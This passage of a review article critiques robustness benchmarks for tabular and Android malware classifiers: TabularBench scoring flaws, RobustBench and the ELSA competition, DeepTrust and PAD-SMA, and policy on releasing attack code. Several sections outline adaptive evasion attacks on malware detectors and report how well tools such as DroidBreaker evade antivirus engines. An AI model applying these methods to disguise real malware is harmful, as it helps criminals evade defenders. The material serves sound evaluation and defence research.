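| RLN | 0.0 → 63.0 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 94.1 → 97.1 | 94 → 96 |
| VIME | 2.4 → 10.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 95 → 92 |
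| STG | 53.6 → 12.1 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 63.8 → 45.2 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 93 → 93 |
| TabNet | 0.4 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5.3 → 58.4 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 97 → 99 |

(The benchmark paper's main table gives 50.3 for the undefended STG model on the intensive-care data. Its appendix and the CAA paper both give 63.8, so 50.3 is probably a copying error.)

Robust accuracy fell after adversarial training in five of these 25 cases, although Simonetto and colleagues write that it improved in all cases. Where it did improve, the gains were large. For example, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate on loans that TabTransformer classified correctly from 89% to 5%.

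Accuracy before the attack was a poor guide to robustness. The undefended phishing models had accuracies between 92.5% and 94.4% before the attack and between 8.9% and 58.0% after it. On the loan data, the correlation between accuracy before and after the attack was 0.15 for models with standard training and 0.76 for adversarially trained models. The phishing and intensive-care data show a similar pattern.

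Part of that higher correlation is automatic, because robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy before the attack, and the two are nearly equal when an attack achieves little. The correlation for adversarially trained botnet models is 1, mainly because the attack hardly changed their scores. These correlations do not show that improving a model's ordinary accuracy would make it more robust.

The results for synthetic data are less clear, since no method was best across all tasks. Simonetto and colleagues report that Cutmix most often gave the best robust accuracy, in seven of 20 combinations of dataset and model. The scores in the appendix do not support this. With adversarial training, Cutmix has the highest robust accuracy in none of the 20 combinations and the lowest in several. The group may have compared the models in some other way, but anyone choosing a defence should use the detailed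 scores.

The perturbation budget can also change which defence scores best. On the phishing data, at the standard budget of 0.5, TabNet scored 91.8% with adversarial training alone and 89.9% with the best version that also used synthetic data. At a budget of 5, Simonetto and colleagues report that adversarial training alone dropped to 0%, while the version with synthetic data stayed above 40%. A budget of 5 is very large. If the code scales features to between 0 and 1, 25 of the 63 features could move across their entire range. Even so, a curve over several budgets would have shown that the small lead at 0.5 depended on the budget.

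### Datasets that separate nothing

The Malware dataset is unsuitable for comparing these defences because of a ceiling effect, meaning the test is so easy that good and mediocre defences all score near the top. All five undefended models have a robust accuracy of at least 93%, and the adversarially trained ones score between 92% and 99%. Simonetto and colleagues themselves dropped Malware from their study of synthetic data because they considered its models completely robust.

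The small differences that remain are hard to interpret. All 20 malware scores, before and after the attack, are whole percentages, which is consistent with a test on about 100 programs. If so, VIME's fall from 95% to 92% is a difference of about three programs. The high scores may also reflect a weak attack rather than robust models.

The botnet data has a milder form of the problem. Of its 60 models, 15 have a robust accuracy of exactly 95.3%, or 388 of the 407 botnet examples in the test set. The attack had almost no effect on most of these models, so their shared score mainly reflects how many botnet examples they recognised before the attack.

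Ceiling effects can hide the benefit of a good defence as well as the weakness of a bad one. Adversarial training raises the RLN botnet detector's measured score by only three points, from 94.1% to 97.1%, but the undefended detector falls to 0% when the attack searches for ten times as many generations. If the defended detector keeps its score under the longer search, the true benefit is about 97 points. Benchmark designers can avoid this problem by strengthening the attack until undefended models score well below the ceiling, and by excluding from the overall ranking any dataset where that is impossible.

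### Models that flag everything

TabularBench attacks only the critical class, so it scores only that class. A model that labels every URL as phishing would correctly classify all 1,000 phishing URLs in the example, and no attack could change its output. Its robust accuracy would be 100%, but it would also block every legitimate site.

Several TabNet models come close to this, as two measures in the appendix show. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four possible outcomes: correct warnings (TP), false alarms (FP), missed cases (FN) and inputs correctly left alone (TN).

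$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect model has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an MCC of about 0. For a model that always gives the same answer, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which software usually reports as 0.

| TabNet model | Robust accuracy (%) | Accuracy on both classes (%) | Precision (%) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
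| Botnet, adversarial training with TVAE | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| Intensive care, adversarial training with CTGAN | 100 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.00 |
| Loans, adversarial training with GOGGLE | 100 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 0.00 |
| Loans, adversarial training only | 0 | 79.9 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Botnet, standard training | 0 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 0.96 |

The first three models flag everything. The fourth flags nothing, so its robust accuracy of zero is little evidence of how attacks affect it. The last is an excellent detector when it isn't attacked, but the attack defeats it on every input, so robust accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from the fourth.

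Across the four datasets in the appendix, 18 models have a robust accuracy above 99%. Every one of them has an MCC below 0.01.

Simonetto and colleagues knew about these failures and left them out of the main figures. Looking for a cause, they compared synthetic loan rows from WGAN, whose models had failed, with rows from two generators they considered healthy, and found no difference that would explain the failures. The generator cannot be the whole explanation, because TabNet also failed on the loan data after adversarial training without synthetic rows.

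The decision threshold may explain more. A model gives each row a score and flags the row if the score is above a threshold. AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random row from the critical class scores higher than a random row from the other class. The intensive-care model in the table flags every patient because all their scores are above its threshold. It still ranks patients well, with an AUC of 0.863, close to the undefended version's 0.870. A different threshold might produce a useful model, but nobody has measured its robustness.

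Many models are heavily biased towards one answer without failing completely, so excluding complete failures is not enough. One STG botnet detector, adversarially trained with TVAE data, has a robust accuracy of 98.3% but a precision of 1.3%. On the test set, it raises about 31,000 false alarms while detecting 400 botnet examples. It still ranked first among the STG entries in a 2024 screenshot of the leaderboard, which displayed its precision but sorted models by robust accuracy.

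One-class scoring also affects the benchmark's conclusions about ordinary performance. The paper's "ID accuracy", measured before the attack, is in effect recall, the share of the critical class that the model recognises. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that CTGAN data gives the best results on this measure, but with standard training, adding it lowered AUC in 18 of 20 combinations of dataset and model. On the loan data, it raised STG's recall from 66% to 84% but lowered accuracy across both classes from 65% to 50%. The CTGAN data seems mostly to have made the models assign more rows to the critical class.

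### Setting a limit on false alarms

A fairer comparison would hold the false alarm rate constant. The researchers would first use separate validation data to set each model's threshold so that it flags the same share of legitimate inputs, such as 5%. They would then run new attacks against each model at that threshold, because attacks made for the old one may have stopped as soon as they crossed it and could give wrong results. A model could no longer rank first by flagging everything, since its threshold would have to let 95% of legitimate inputs through.

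TabularBench did not do this, but readers can calculate the false-alarm rates of its phishing models from their accuracy and recall, because half the URLs are legitimate. The table shows percentages for each model before and after adversarial training.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Legitimate sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 7 → 8 |
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 6 → 8 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 6 → 9 |
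| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 9 → 22 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5 → 59 |

TabNet has the highest robust accuracy of the five defended models, but it also flags more than half of all legitimate sites, which would make it useless as a filter. VIME is clearly the most robust of the three models with similar false-alarm rates. STG is harder to rank because its robust accuracy at a false-alarm rate of 8% is unknown.

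The same check matters for the claim that standard training with synthetic data can beat adversarial training without it. Simonetto and colleagues cite GOGGLE and CTGAN on the phishing data as examples. The clearest case in the appendix is TabNet, which scored 94.8% with CTGAN data and 91.8% with adversarial training, but both models flag about 59% of legitimate sites. With GOGGLE data, TabNet scored only 89.6%.

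For the loan model whose robustness rose from 7.9% to 70.3%, a similar calculation shows that the share of good borrowers it would turn away rose from about 38% to 45%. A lender would want to know about that increase. Recall before the attack rose by only about four points, so the improvement in robustness is far too large to attribute to a shift in the threshold alone.

The right limit depends on how common the critical class is, so reporting robust accuracy at several limits would let users pick the one that best fits their situation.

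A benchmark that credits a defence for rejecting attacks should also record a false alarm for each honest input the defence rejects. This applies to the check that Itzhakev and colleagues propose, which compares each row with ordinary rows of the class the model assigned to it. For example, an altered phishing row that the model classifies as legitimate would have to resemble real legitimate sites to pass.

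### Budgets in money

A perturbation budget of 0.5 is a poor guide to what an attack would cost. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) proposes measuring attacks by the attacker's expenses instead of by distance. Its example is a fraud detector that considers a payment's amount and the device that sent it. Switching between an Android phone and an iPhone costs money, although there is no obvious distance between the two.

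In their framework, each change to a feature has a cost, and the cost of an attack is the sum over all changed features. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, which ordinary distances do not allow. A cost-bounded attacker can spend up to a fixed amount on each input. A utility-bounded attacker compares the cost with the gain g, such as the money a fraudulent payment would bring in, and goes ahead only if the profit is at least τ:

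$$g(x) - c(x, x') \ge \tau$$

If the attack does not change the gain, this is the same as giving each input its own budget of g(x) − τ. An attacker who only wants to break even would spend up to $200 on a $200 payment and up to $2,000 on a $2,000 payment.

Scoring defences by money lost instead of robust accuracy can reverse their ranking. Suppose an attacker targets 100 fraudulent payments. Defence A lets through ten payments of $200 and defence B lets through two of $2,000. B has the higher robust accuracy, at 98% against 90%, but the bank loses $4,000 with B and only $2,000 with A.

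Kireev and colleagues tested their framework on Twitter bots, card payments and home loans. For the bots, they assumed that the attacker could buy older accounts, likes and retweets on darknet markets. They found that adversarial training with the same cost budget for every input can weaken a model against attackers who pursue profit. Training with budgets tied to the attacker's gain from each input worked well against both profit-seeking attackers and those with a fixed budget, presumably because it concentrates protection on the most valuable inputs.

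Prices are uncertain, and defenders know less about them than attackers do. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound, because a model that resists attacks at low prices also resists them at higher ones. But a very low bound would make every model look weak, and two groups with different price lists would get different scores for the same model. A package that uses cost budgets should therefore include its price list and the reasons for it.

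The experiments also excluded features that depend on one another, so they do not show how cost budgets work alongside domain constraints. TabularBench could probably combine the two. Its search attack, MOEVA, works with any distance measure, but its gradient attack would need new code to bring a row back within a dollar budget.

### When a difference between two defences means something

Some differences between defences' scores come from the choice of test inputs. Suppose defence A correctly classifies 560 of 1,000 phishing URLs under attack, and defence B correctly classifies 590. Since both were tested on the same URLs, only the URLs that one classified correctly and the other didn't can show which defence is better. McNemar's test counts the URLs that only A classified correctly and those that only B did, then divides the difference between these two counts by the square root of their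 sum.

| | Only A resists | Only B resists | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences mostly fail on the same URLs | 40 | 70 | 30 / √110 ≈ 2.9 |
| Defences often fail on different URLs | 185 | 215 | 30 / √400 = 1.5 |

A value above about 1.96 would be unusual if the defences were equally good, so the same three-point lead is convincing in the first row and weak in the second. Readers can run this test only if the package includes the result for each URL, not just the totals.

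A defence's score also depends on luck in training, because training the same network from different random starting points usually produces somewhat different models. Simonetto and colleagues report averages over five seeds, but the accuracy before the attack has a standard deviation of 0.000 for every model. This suggests that they trained each model once and attacked it five times. If so, the spread they report, usually below one percentage point, reflects randomness in the attack and not variation between training runs.

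To compare two training methods, researchers need several trained models for each. If five models trained with method A score 52%, 55%, 57%, 60% and 61%, and five trained with method B score 56%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 64%, B leads by three points on average. The standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Someone who had trained only one model with each method could have reported anything from a 12-point lead for B to a five-point lead for A.

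More seeds cannot correct for a weak attack. If defence A scores 57% and defence B scores 60%, B may lead only because the attack is worse at finding its weaknesses. *TabularBench* states that it includes no adaptive attacks, which are designed to target one particular defence. Until someone runs them, a lead that persists when the attack searches for longer is more credible than one measured at a single setting.

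The half-point gap between the adversarially trained TabTransformer and RLN phishing models, at 56.7% and 56.2%, is not meaningful because it is smaller than the variation between repeated attacks on the same model. TabTransformer's 62-point gain on the loans data is too large to be explained by sampling error, and a lucky training run is unlikely because RLN gained 63 points on the same data. TabTransformer's gain could still shrink under an attack designed for adversarially trained models.

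## Running a public leaderboard or competition

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks the defences entered in a shared benchmark. A competition works the same way but closes on a set date and names winners. Besides fixing the data, the attack and the scoring rule, organisers must decide who runs the attack, what entrants can see beforehand, and how to correct a score that later proves too high.

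### RobustBench and its fixed attack

Image researchers answered these questions first. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a leaderboard for image classifiers. Its main table uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the attack may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

To enter, a group must publish a paper about its method and send the organisers its trained model. The organisers run the attack themselves, so a score does not depend on the entrant's testing. A group that has not yet sent its model can run the attack and receive a temporary entry, but the organisers mark it as unverified and may remove it. The photographs, their labels and the attack code are public. A group may keep its model private, but outsiders then cannot check its score.

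The fixed attack, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and try to raise different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Square Attack is a black-box method. AutoAttack needs no tuning for each model, so nobody can make a defence look good by choosing poor attack settings.

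RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are mostly zero, models that make random choices when classifying, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often make gradient attacks fail without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack reliably measures their robustness.

Even permitted models can receive scores that are too high, so each entry also lists the best known robust accuracy, which anyone can lower by submitting a stronger attack. The largest correction in the paper concerns a defence by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. The organisers noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the white-box attacks run before it, although white-box attacks have more information. They ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead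 of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points below the white-box result.

Organisers make mistakes too. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues announced that they had been resizing and cropping test images that were already the right size. The error affected a table for ordinary image damage, such as fog and blur, and correcting it swapped the top two entries.

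RobustBench seems to have slowed since then. In May 2026, the model list distributed with its software had no CIFAR-10 entry later than 2024 for the main attack. The leading model had a robust accuracy of 73.7%, about eight percentage points above the best model from 2020. An early 2026 record in Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, showed that the project's code had last changed about eleven months earlier.

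Like RobustBench, TabularBench has a leaderboard that uses one fixed attack, in its case CAA, and invites outside submissions. It opened in 2024 with more than 200 evaluations of models that Simonetto and colleagues had trained. These initial results compare defences as one group implemented and tuned them. A method's inventors might get better results with it, and outside submissions would show whether they can.

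### How the ELSA competition worked

Android malware detection has had a public contest with outside entrants. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, announced the Robust Android Malware Detection competition for SaTML 2025, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning held in Denmark that April. The competition grew out of ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI. The competition's website lists four organisers from the University of Cagliari, including Sotgiu and Pintor.

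Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017–2019. The test apps were newer, dating from January 2020 to June 2022. The competition had three tracks.

| Track | What changes | What decides the ranking | False-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 25, 50 or 100 features in an app's row | Share of malware detected after 100 changes | 1% |
| 2 | The app itself | Share of malware detected after the attack | 1% |
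| 3 | Nothing, but the apps get newer | F1 over four test periods | None |

Tracks 1 and 2 used the same 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps. According to ELSA's published rules, an app counted as malware if at least ten antivirus engines flagged it, and the organisers discarded apps flagged by one to nine. Chow and colleagues warned about high thresholds like this, so the detection rates before the attack are probably somewhat too high.

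Unlike in RobustBench, the entrants ran the attack themselves. They ran the organisers' code, which classified the test apps, attacked them and wrote a label and a score for each app to a file, which the entrants then uploaded. This saves the organisers a lot of computing, but they cannot tell from a file of labels whether the entrant ran the attack correctly. The rules therefore required entrants to provide the code and random seeds needed to repeat the whole process, and said that the organisers could re-evaluate any entry. The file also contains the per-app results that McNemar's test requires.

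The organisers hid very little. In Tracks 1 and 2, the harmless and malicious apps came in separate sets, so entrants knew every label. They also had the attack code. Track 3 left out the labels but identified each app by its hash, a fingerprint that anyone can look up on VirusTotal. The competition relied on its rules to prevent misuse. Entrants could train only on the supplied training data and could not use lists of known malware.

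### The results

DeepTrust, by a team at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, won Track 1. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the method and reports the results of all three tracks. The figures in this table are percentages, except in the last column, where a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Harmless apps flagged | Malware detected, no attack | 25 features changed | 50 | 100 | App itself changed | Score over time |
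|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 77.7 | 0.782 |
| SecSVM | 0.44 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 0.760 |
| C-PCT | 0.40 | 59.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 35.8 | 0.616 |
| DREBIN | 0.36 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.793 |

DeepTrust scored 77.7% in Track 2 but was not an official entry, so the best official result was C-PCT's 35.8%. DREBIN, the oldest detector, had the highest score in Track 3 even though the feature-space attack reduced its detection rate to zero. A buyer who cared only about malware that changes naturally over time would choose a different detector than a buyer who expected deliberate evasion.

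### What "266% better" hides

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that DeepTrust outperformed the next-best competitor by up to 266%. The figure compares the detection rates after 100 changes:

$$\frac{19.92 - 5.44}{5.44} \approx 2.66$$

DeepTrust detected 249 of the 1,250 altered malicious apps, and SecSVM detected 68. The lead of 14.5 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but DeepTrust, the winner, still missed about four in five of the apps.

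The percentage also depends heavily on how low the rival's score is. By the same calculation, DeepTrust is about 760% better than SVM-CB and 8,200% better than C-PCT, and the percentage is undefined for DREBIN, which scored zero.

The runner-up was not a new competitor either, as the organisers supplied SecSVM and DREBIN as baselines in a code collection called *android detectors*. In a separate experiment, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network without any defence, and it detected 5.2% of the malware after 100 changes. The runner-up in this track therefore detected about three more malicious apps than the undefended network.

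The remaining rivals had other purposes. SVM-CB reduces a detector's reliance on features that become less reliable over time, and C-PCT helps a network learn from new apps without losing its earlier correct answers. Competition organisers co-wrote the papers that introduced SecSVM, SVM-CB and C-PCT. DeepTrust was the only new method from outside the organisers' group, and only one of its rivals had been designed to resist evasion. Because DeepTrust beat a small field, the result does not show that it beat the best defences in the literature.

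The detectors' detection rates were not directly comparable, even though both met the false-alarm limit. DeepTrust flagged 49 of the 5,000 harmless apps, one below the limit, while SecSVM flagged 22. Setting SecSVM's threshold to allow 49 false alarms would have raised its detection rate, though probably not enough to match DeepTrust's. Because the sample had only 5,000 harmless apps, DeepTrust's long-run false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.3%, so a new sample might have disqualified it.

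The paper's introduction also inflates a percentage for Track 2. It states a lead of up to 217%, but the results section correctly reports 117%, the relative increase from 35.8% to 77.7%.

### Tuning a defence to the competition's attack

Repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its place on a leaderboard can produce improvements that don't carry over outside it. The usual worry is that the model overfits the test data, but on robustness benchmarks a defence can also overfit the attack used to evaluate it.

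Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used the competition's attack to design DeepTrust. They trained many networks and searched for settings that gave high detection rates with 0, 25, 50 and 100 changed features, penalizing false alarms. They then chose the combination of networks that best resisted the attack and adjusted its thresholds by hand to meet the false-alarm limit.

The rules allowed this, and the search for training settings used apps set aside from the training data. That precaution guards against memorising the test apps, but not against fitting the attack, because the test used the same attack again. An attacker who searched in another way might find weaknesses that the settings were not chosen to remove.

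A secret attack would prevent such tuning, but the organisers would have to run every entry themselves, and entrants could not check their own scores. As a compromise, the organisers could release one attack for development and keep another secret for the final ranking.

### How a defence can mislead a search

The main objection to any fixed attack is that it measures resistance only to that attack. A defence can score well by hiding the information the attack needs, even though someone who knows how the defence works can easily fool it.

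The attack in Track 1 is a genetic algorithm, like MOEVA, and favours feature changes that lower the detector's malware score. It stops when the score falls below the threshold or it runs out of attempts. The rules describe an attacker who knows the model and has unrestricted access to it, but the supplied code uses only the model's output score and the list of features.

DeepTrust combines two neural networks. Network A had strong adversarial training and network B had a weaker version. For each app, DeepTrust follows these steps:

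1. If A's score is at least 0.78, report A's score.
2. Otherwise, if B's score is at least 0.5, report B's score.
3. Otherwise, report A's score, unless an additional anomaly detector selects B's.

An app counts as malware if its reported score is at least 0.5. Suppose the attack tries two edits on a malicious app and gets these invented scores.

| Version | Network A | Network B | Reported score |
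|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| First edit | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Second edit | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The second edit brings both networks closer to answering "harmless", but the reported score rises because DeepTrust has switched from A to B. The genetic algorithm will therefore prefer the first edit and may discard the second. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues present this confusion as a strength, arguing that an attacker cannot easily infer which network produced the score and so has to start again blindly after fooling one.

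An attacker who knows the design does not have to guess. By the published rules, DeepTrust always classifies an app as harmless if both networks score it below 0.5, whatever the anomaly detector does. An adaptive attack could therefore ignore the reported score and look for an altered app x′ such that

$$\max\big(A(x'),\, B(x')\big) < 0.5$$

Both networks have gradients, so the attack could use them to calculate which features to change instead of searching by trial and error. It would also match the attacker described in the competition's rules more closely than the supplied code does.

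Some of DeepTrust's advantage would probably survive, because fooling two networks is harder than fooling one. After 100 changes, Network A alone detected 12.4% of the malware, compared with DeepTrust's 19.9%, and had more false alarms (1.7%). But this comparison doesn't separate the real difficulty of fooling both networks from the confusion caused by switching between them. In two experiments that paired an adversarially trained network with an undefended one, using them in sequence added less than one percentage point to detection after 100 changes, so adversarial training accounted for most of the benefit.

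DeepTrust would probably have met RobustBench's entry rules, because it makes no random choices, solves no optimisation problem and contains networks with usable gradients. Entry rules can exclude known ways of misleading an attack, but a new design may mislead it in another way.

### Is the 77.7% open to the same objection?

The Track 2 result deserves more suspicion than the Track 1 result. DeepTrust recognised 979 of the malicious apps before the attack and 971 after it, so the attack made it miss only eight. In Track 1, just 25 feature changes made it miss 438.

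Changing real apps is harder than changing rows in a table, which may explain part of the difference. The Track 2 attack collects possible edits, such as adding a permission or disguising the name of a component, and keeps those that can be applied to the app without a build error. A genetic algorithm then searches for a combination of these edits that lowers the malware score. Testing a combination requires rebuilding the app and running the whole detector, so each attempt takes far more computing than in Track 1.

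C-PCT's results suggest that the app-level attack is weak against neural networks. C-PCT detected only 0.2% of malware after 100 feature changes but 35.8% after the app-level attack. The attack did reduce DREBIN's detection rate from 77.3% to 3.8%, but DREBIN is a linear model. Each feature adds a fixed amount to its score, so a search can improve its result one edit at a time. DeepTrust also switches between scores, which can mislead this search as it can in Track 1.

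The published Track 2 results don't include an undefended network, or networks A and B separately. If an undefended network also kept most of its detection rate, the 77.7% would mainly reflect a weak attack. If it lost most of its detection rate and network A did not, the robustness would be due to adversarial training. An attack that targets both A and B directly would be a more demanding test.

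In later work, Scano and colleagues report that DroidBreaker fooled three other detectors on an average of 85% of apps from the ELSA data within ten queries, but they did not test DeepTrust. Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on DeepTrust since the competition, which is weak evidence of robustness because few people may have tried.

### A defence that survived 15 attacks

PAD-SMA, another Android defence, shows how far a score can fall. It combines adversarial training with a second model that checks for signs of tampering. In its original evaluation, its accuracy stayed above 83.45% against 15 gradient attacks that could change any number of features. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) retested it with a new attack, σ-binary, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*.

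| Features the attack could change | Attack success rate against PAD-SMA (%) |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 36.3 |
| Up to 50 | 89.8 |
| No limit | 94.6 |

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi distinguish oblivious attacks, which ignore the tampering detector, from adaptive ones, which must fool both models at once. Their attack adds the two goals together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{malware}} + C \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{tampering}}$$

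The first term falls as the malware detector's output moves towards "harmless", and the second falls as the tampering detector rates tampering as less likely. The attack searches for a weight C that balances the two terms. An attack on DeepTrust could combine the scores of networks A and B in much the same way.

The earlier attacks also had a more basic problem with rounding. Most Android features are either 0 or 1, but gradient attacks produce fractions that the code must round at the end. If an attack raises 40 features from 0 to 0.3 each, ordinary rounding sets them all back to 0 and undoes the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi showed this with CW, a well-known attack from image research. CW fooled an undefended network on 49% of inputs with the better of two older rounding methods, and on all of them with their own method.

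Much of PAD-SMA's apparent strength therefore seems to have come from poorly adapted attacks. In the new tests, even a version of PGD succeeded against it 79.9% of the time. Running 15 attacks adds little if most of them share the same faults.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested these attacks in feature space and did not build the altered apps, so the success rate with no limit on the number of features changed may include changes that would be hard to make in a working app. The result for up to 50 features is more relevant to real attackers, though it has the same limitation. PAD-SMA remained the most robust of the eight models under unlimited changes, but it led the next one by only two percentage points.

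### Why organisers still use fixed attacks

Adaptive attacks take an expert's time, and experts differ in skill, so scores for defences attacked by different people may not be comparable. According to RobustBench's website, adaptive evaluations cannot by definition be standardised. A fixed attack gives every entry the same test and requires little more than computing time.

Relying on volunteers has not worked well either. Croce and colleagues describe RobustML, an earlier site that collected claims about defences and depended entirely on other people to test them. Too few did, and the site fell out of date. Asking inventors to attack their own defences does not guarantee that the defences are robust. Tramèr and colleagues broke many whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks.

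A fixed attack also supports a definite conclusion. Calculating exact robust accuracy is infeasible for most neural networks, but every successful attack proves that the model fails on that input. It follows that

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{score under the best known attack} \le \text{score under the fixed attack}$$

DeepTrust's true detection rate with 100 feature changes is thus at most 19.9% on these apps, and showing that DREBIN fails doesn't require an adaptive attack. In a constrained domain, the bound holds only if the successful inputs are valid. For Track 2, this means the apps must build without errors and also work.

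Upper bounds do not prove a ranking, however, because a better attack could push the leader below its rivals. The risk depends on the attack and the entries. For the leading RobustBench model in 2021, AutoAttack gave 66.58% and the best known attack gave 66.56%. The top entries there used variations on adversarial training, and researchers had spent years improving attacks on such models. Android benchmarks lack that history, and the PAD-SMA result shows that the gap can exceed 70 percentage points.

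The easiest improvement would be to run the fixed attack on every entry and adaptive attacks only on the leaders. In Track 1, the ELSA organisers would have had to design an attack for only one defence, and its authors had already described how it chooses between its networks. A second column for the best known score, as in RobustBench, would let later attackers correct the result after the prizes were awarded.

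## Deciding what to release and to whom

Outsiders can correct a benchmark score only if they can obtain the model, data and attack code behind it. Some of these materials could also help a criminal disguise malware, or reveal something about a borrower or patient. Researchers therefore have to decide, for each part of a package, whether to publish it, share it privately or withhold it.

| Item | Cost to later researchers if the authors withhold it | Risk if the authors publish it |
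|---|---|---|
| Data | They cannot train on the same rows, check labels or compute new features | Records may identify people; malware files can infect a computer |
| Attack code | They must rebuild the attack from the paper, and their version may be weaker or stronger | Criminals may use it to evade detectors |
| Altered samples | They cannot check whether the attack produced working objects | Criminals get finished malware that some detectors miss |
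| Trained models | They must repeat the training and may end up with a different model | Attackers can practise on a copy; the model may leak facts about its training records |
| Functionality tests | They cannot tell a faulty attack from a faulty setup | Small, though criminals could use them to check their own altered malware |

Attack code that only changes feature values in a table is usually safer to publish than code that rewrites malware, because an attacker who finds values that seem likely to evade a detector must still build malware that has them. Loan data is a partial exception, since an applicant can simply enter a changed income on a form.

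The case for release is strongest for functionality tests, but Scano and colleagues found that none of the ten earlier Android attacks they surveyed came with them. Altered samples become more valuable as the attack code ages, because researchers can still examine them after the code stops working.

### The argument over attack code

Scano and colleagues published DroidBreaker, their tool for altering Android malware, so that others can reproduce their results, compare attacks fairly and design better defences. They acknowledge that criminals could misuse it, so they state the tool's purpose, provide guidelines for responsible use, and license it under terms that forbid harmful applications.

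Their own results show what a criminal could gain. When they submitted malicious apps to VirusTotal and allowed the attack ten queries per app, the average share of antivirus engines that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. Signing the apps with a new certificate, which takes almost no skill, lowered the share only to 22%. A licence will not deter someone who is already distributing malware, so the case for open release depends on defenders gaining more from the code than attackers do.

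Defenders may know little about attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a study of 28 organisations, found that only five claimed a working knowledge of them. It proposed that researchers register each new attack in MITRE ATT&CK, a searchable catalogue that security analysts already use. An entry there describes a technique and suggests ways to detect it, so researchers can register an attack without publishing a working tool. Simonetto and colleagues go further and offer both their attack and their trained models, partly to encourage stronger attacks. They expect the resulting improvements in defences to offset the potential harm.

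Pierazzi and colleagues were more cautious. They put their code and data in a private repository and set up a website explaining how to request access. Their attack took less than two minutes on average to make a malicious app evade a hardened detector, and they concluded that producing such malware automatically was a realistic threat. The KuafuDet team, which runs another Android malware project, explicitly says it checks who is asking because of the risk of misuse. According to KuafuDet's *Unleash the Magic for Android*, students must have their adviser write, and academic staff must write from a university account.

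The disagreement is largely about whether such checks can block criminals without blocking critics. Scano and colleagues did obtain the code by Pierazzi and colleagues, and needed two corrections to get its apps running. (They list the code as publicly available, so either the lab has opened it since or they counted access on request as public.) ADE's code was public, yet Scano and colleagues were still finding serious faults in it in 2026. These two cases provide no evidence that open code gets tested sooner.

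A reasonable compromise is to publish everything needed to score a defence and restrict only the component that writes changes into live malware. USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, recommended a similar split for 2026. Authors could put sensitive material in an archive that grants access on request, but the rest had to be public. Reviewers could reject a paper if they disagreed with the authors' reasons for withholding something.

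For 2027, USENIX lists "adversarial risk" among the acceptable reasons for withholding material, along with licensing restrictions and harm to study subjects. Authors should still show the material to reviewers if they can. USENIX also made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one, so authors can now submit an attack without a separate discussion of misuse.

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, is more lenient. Under its checklist, reproduced in *Frame the adversary* (2026), reviewers should not reject a paper simply for lacking code unless code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. That paper answers "yes" to the question about open code, but justifies the answer by promising a link after acceptance.

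### Ways of giving access

Even public datasets come with different terms. Simonetto and colleagues required every dataset in TabularBench to be public, but the five have five different licences:

| Dataset | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | CC0 | None |
| Phishing | CC BY 4.0 | Credit the source |
| Malware features | MIT | Keep the licence notice |
| Botnet | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | No commercial use; share adapted versions on the same terms |
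| Intensive care (WiDS) | PhysioNet Restricted Health Data License 1.5.0 | Follow the archive's rules for restricted health data |

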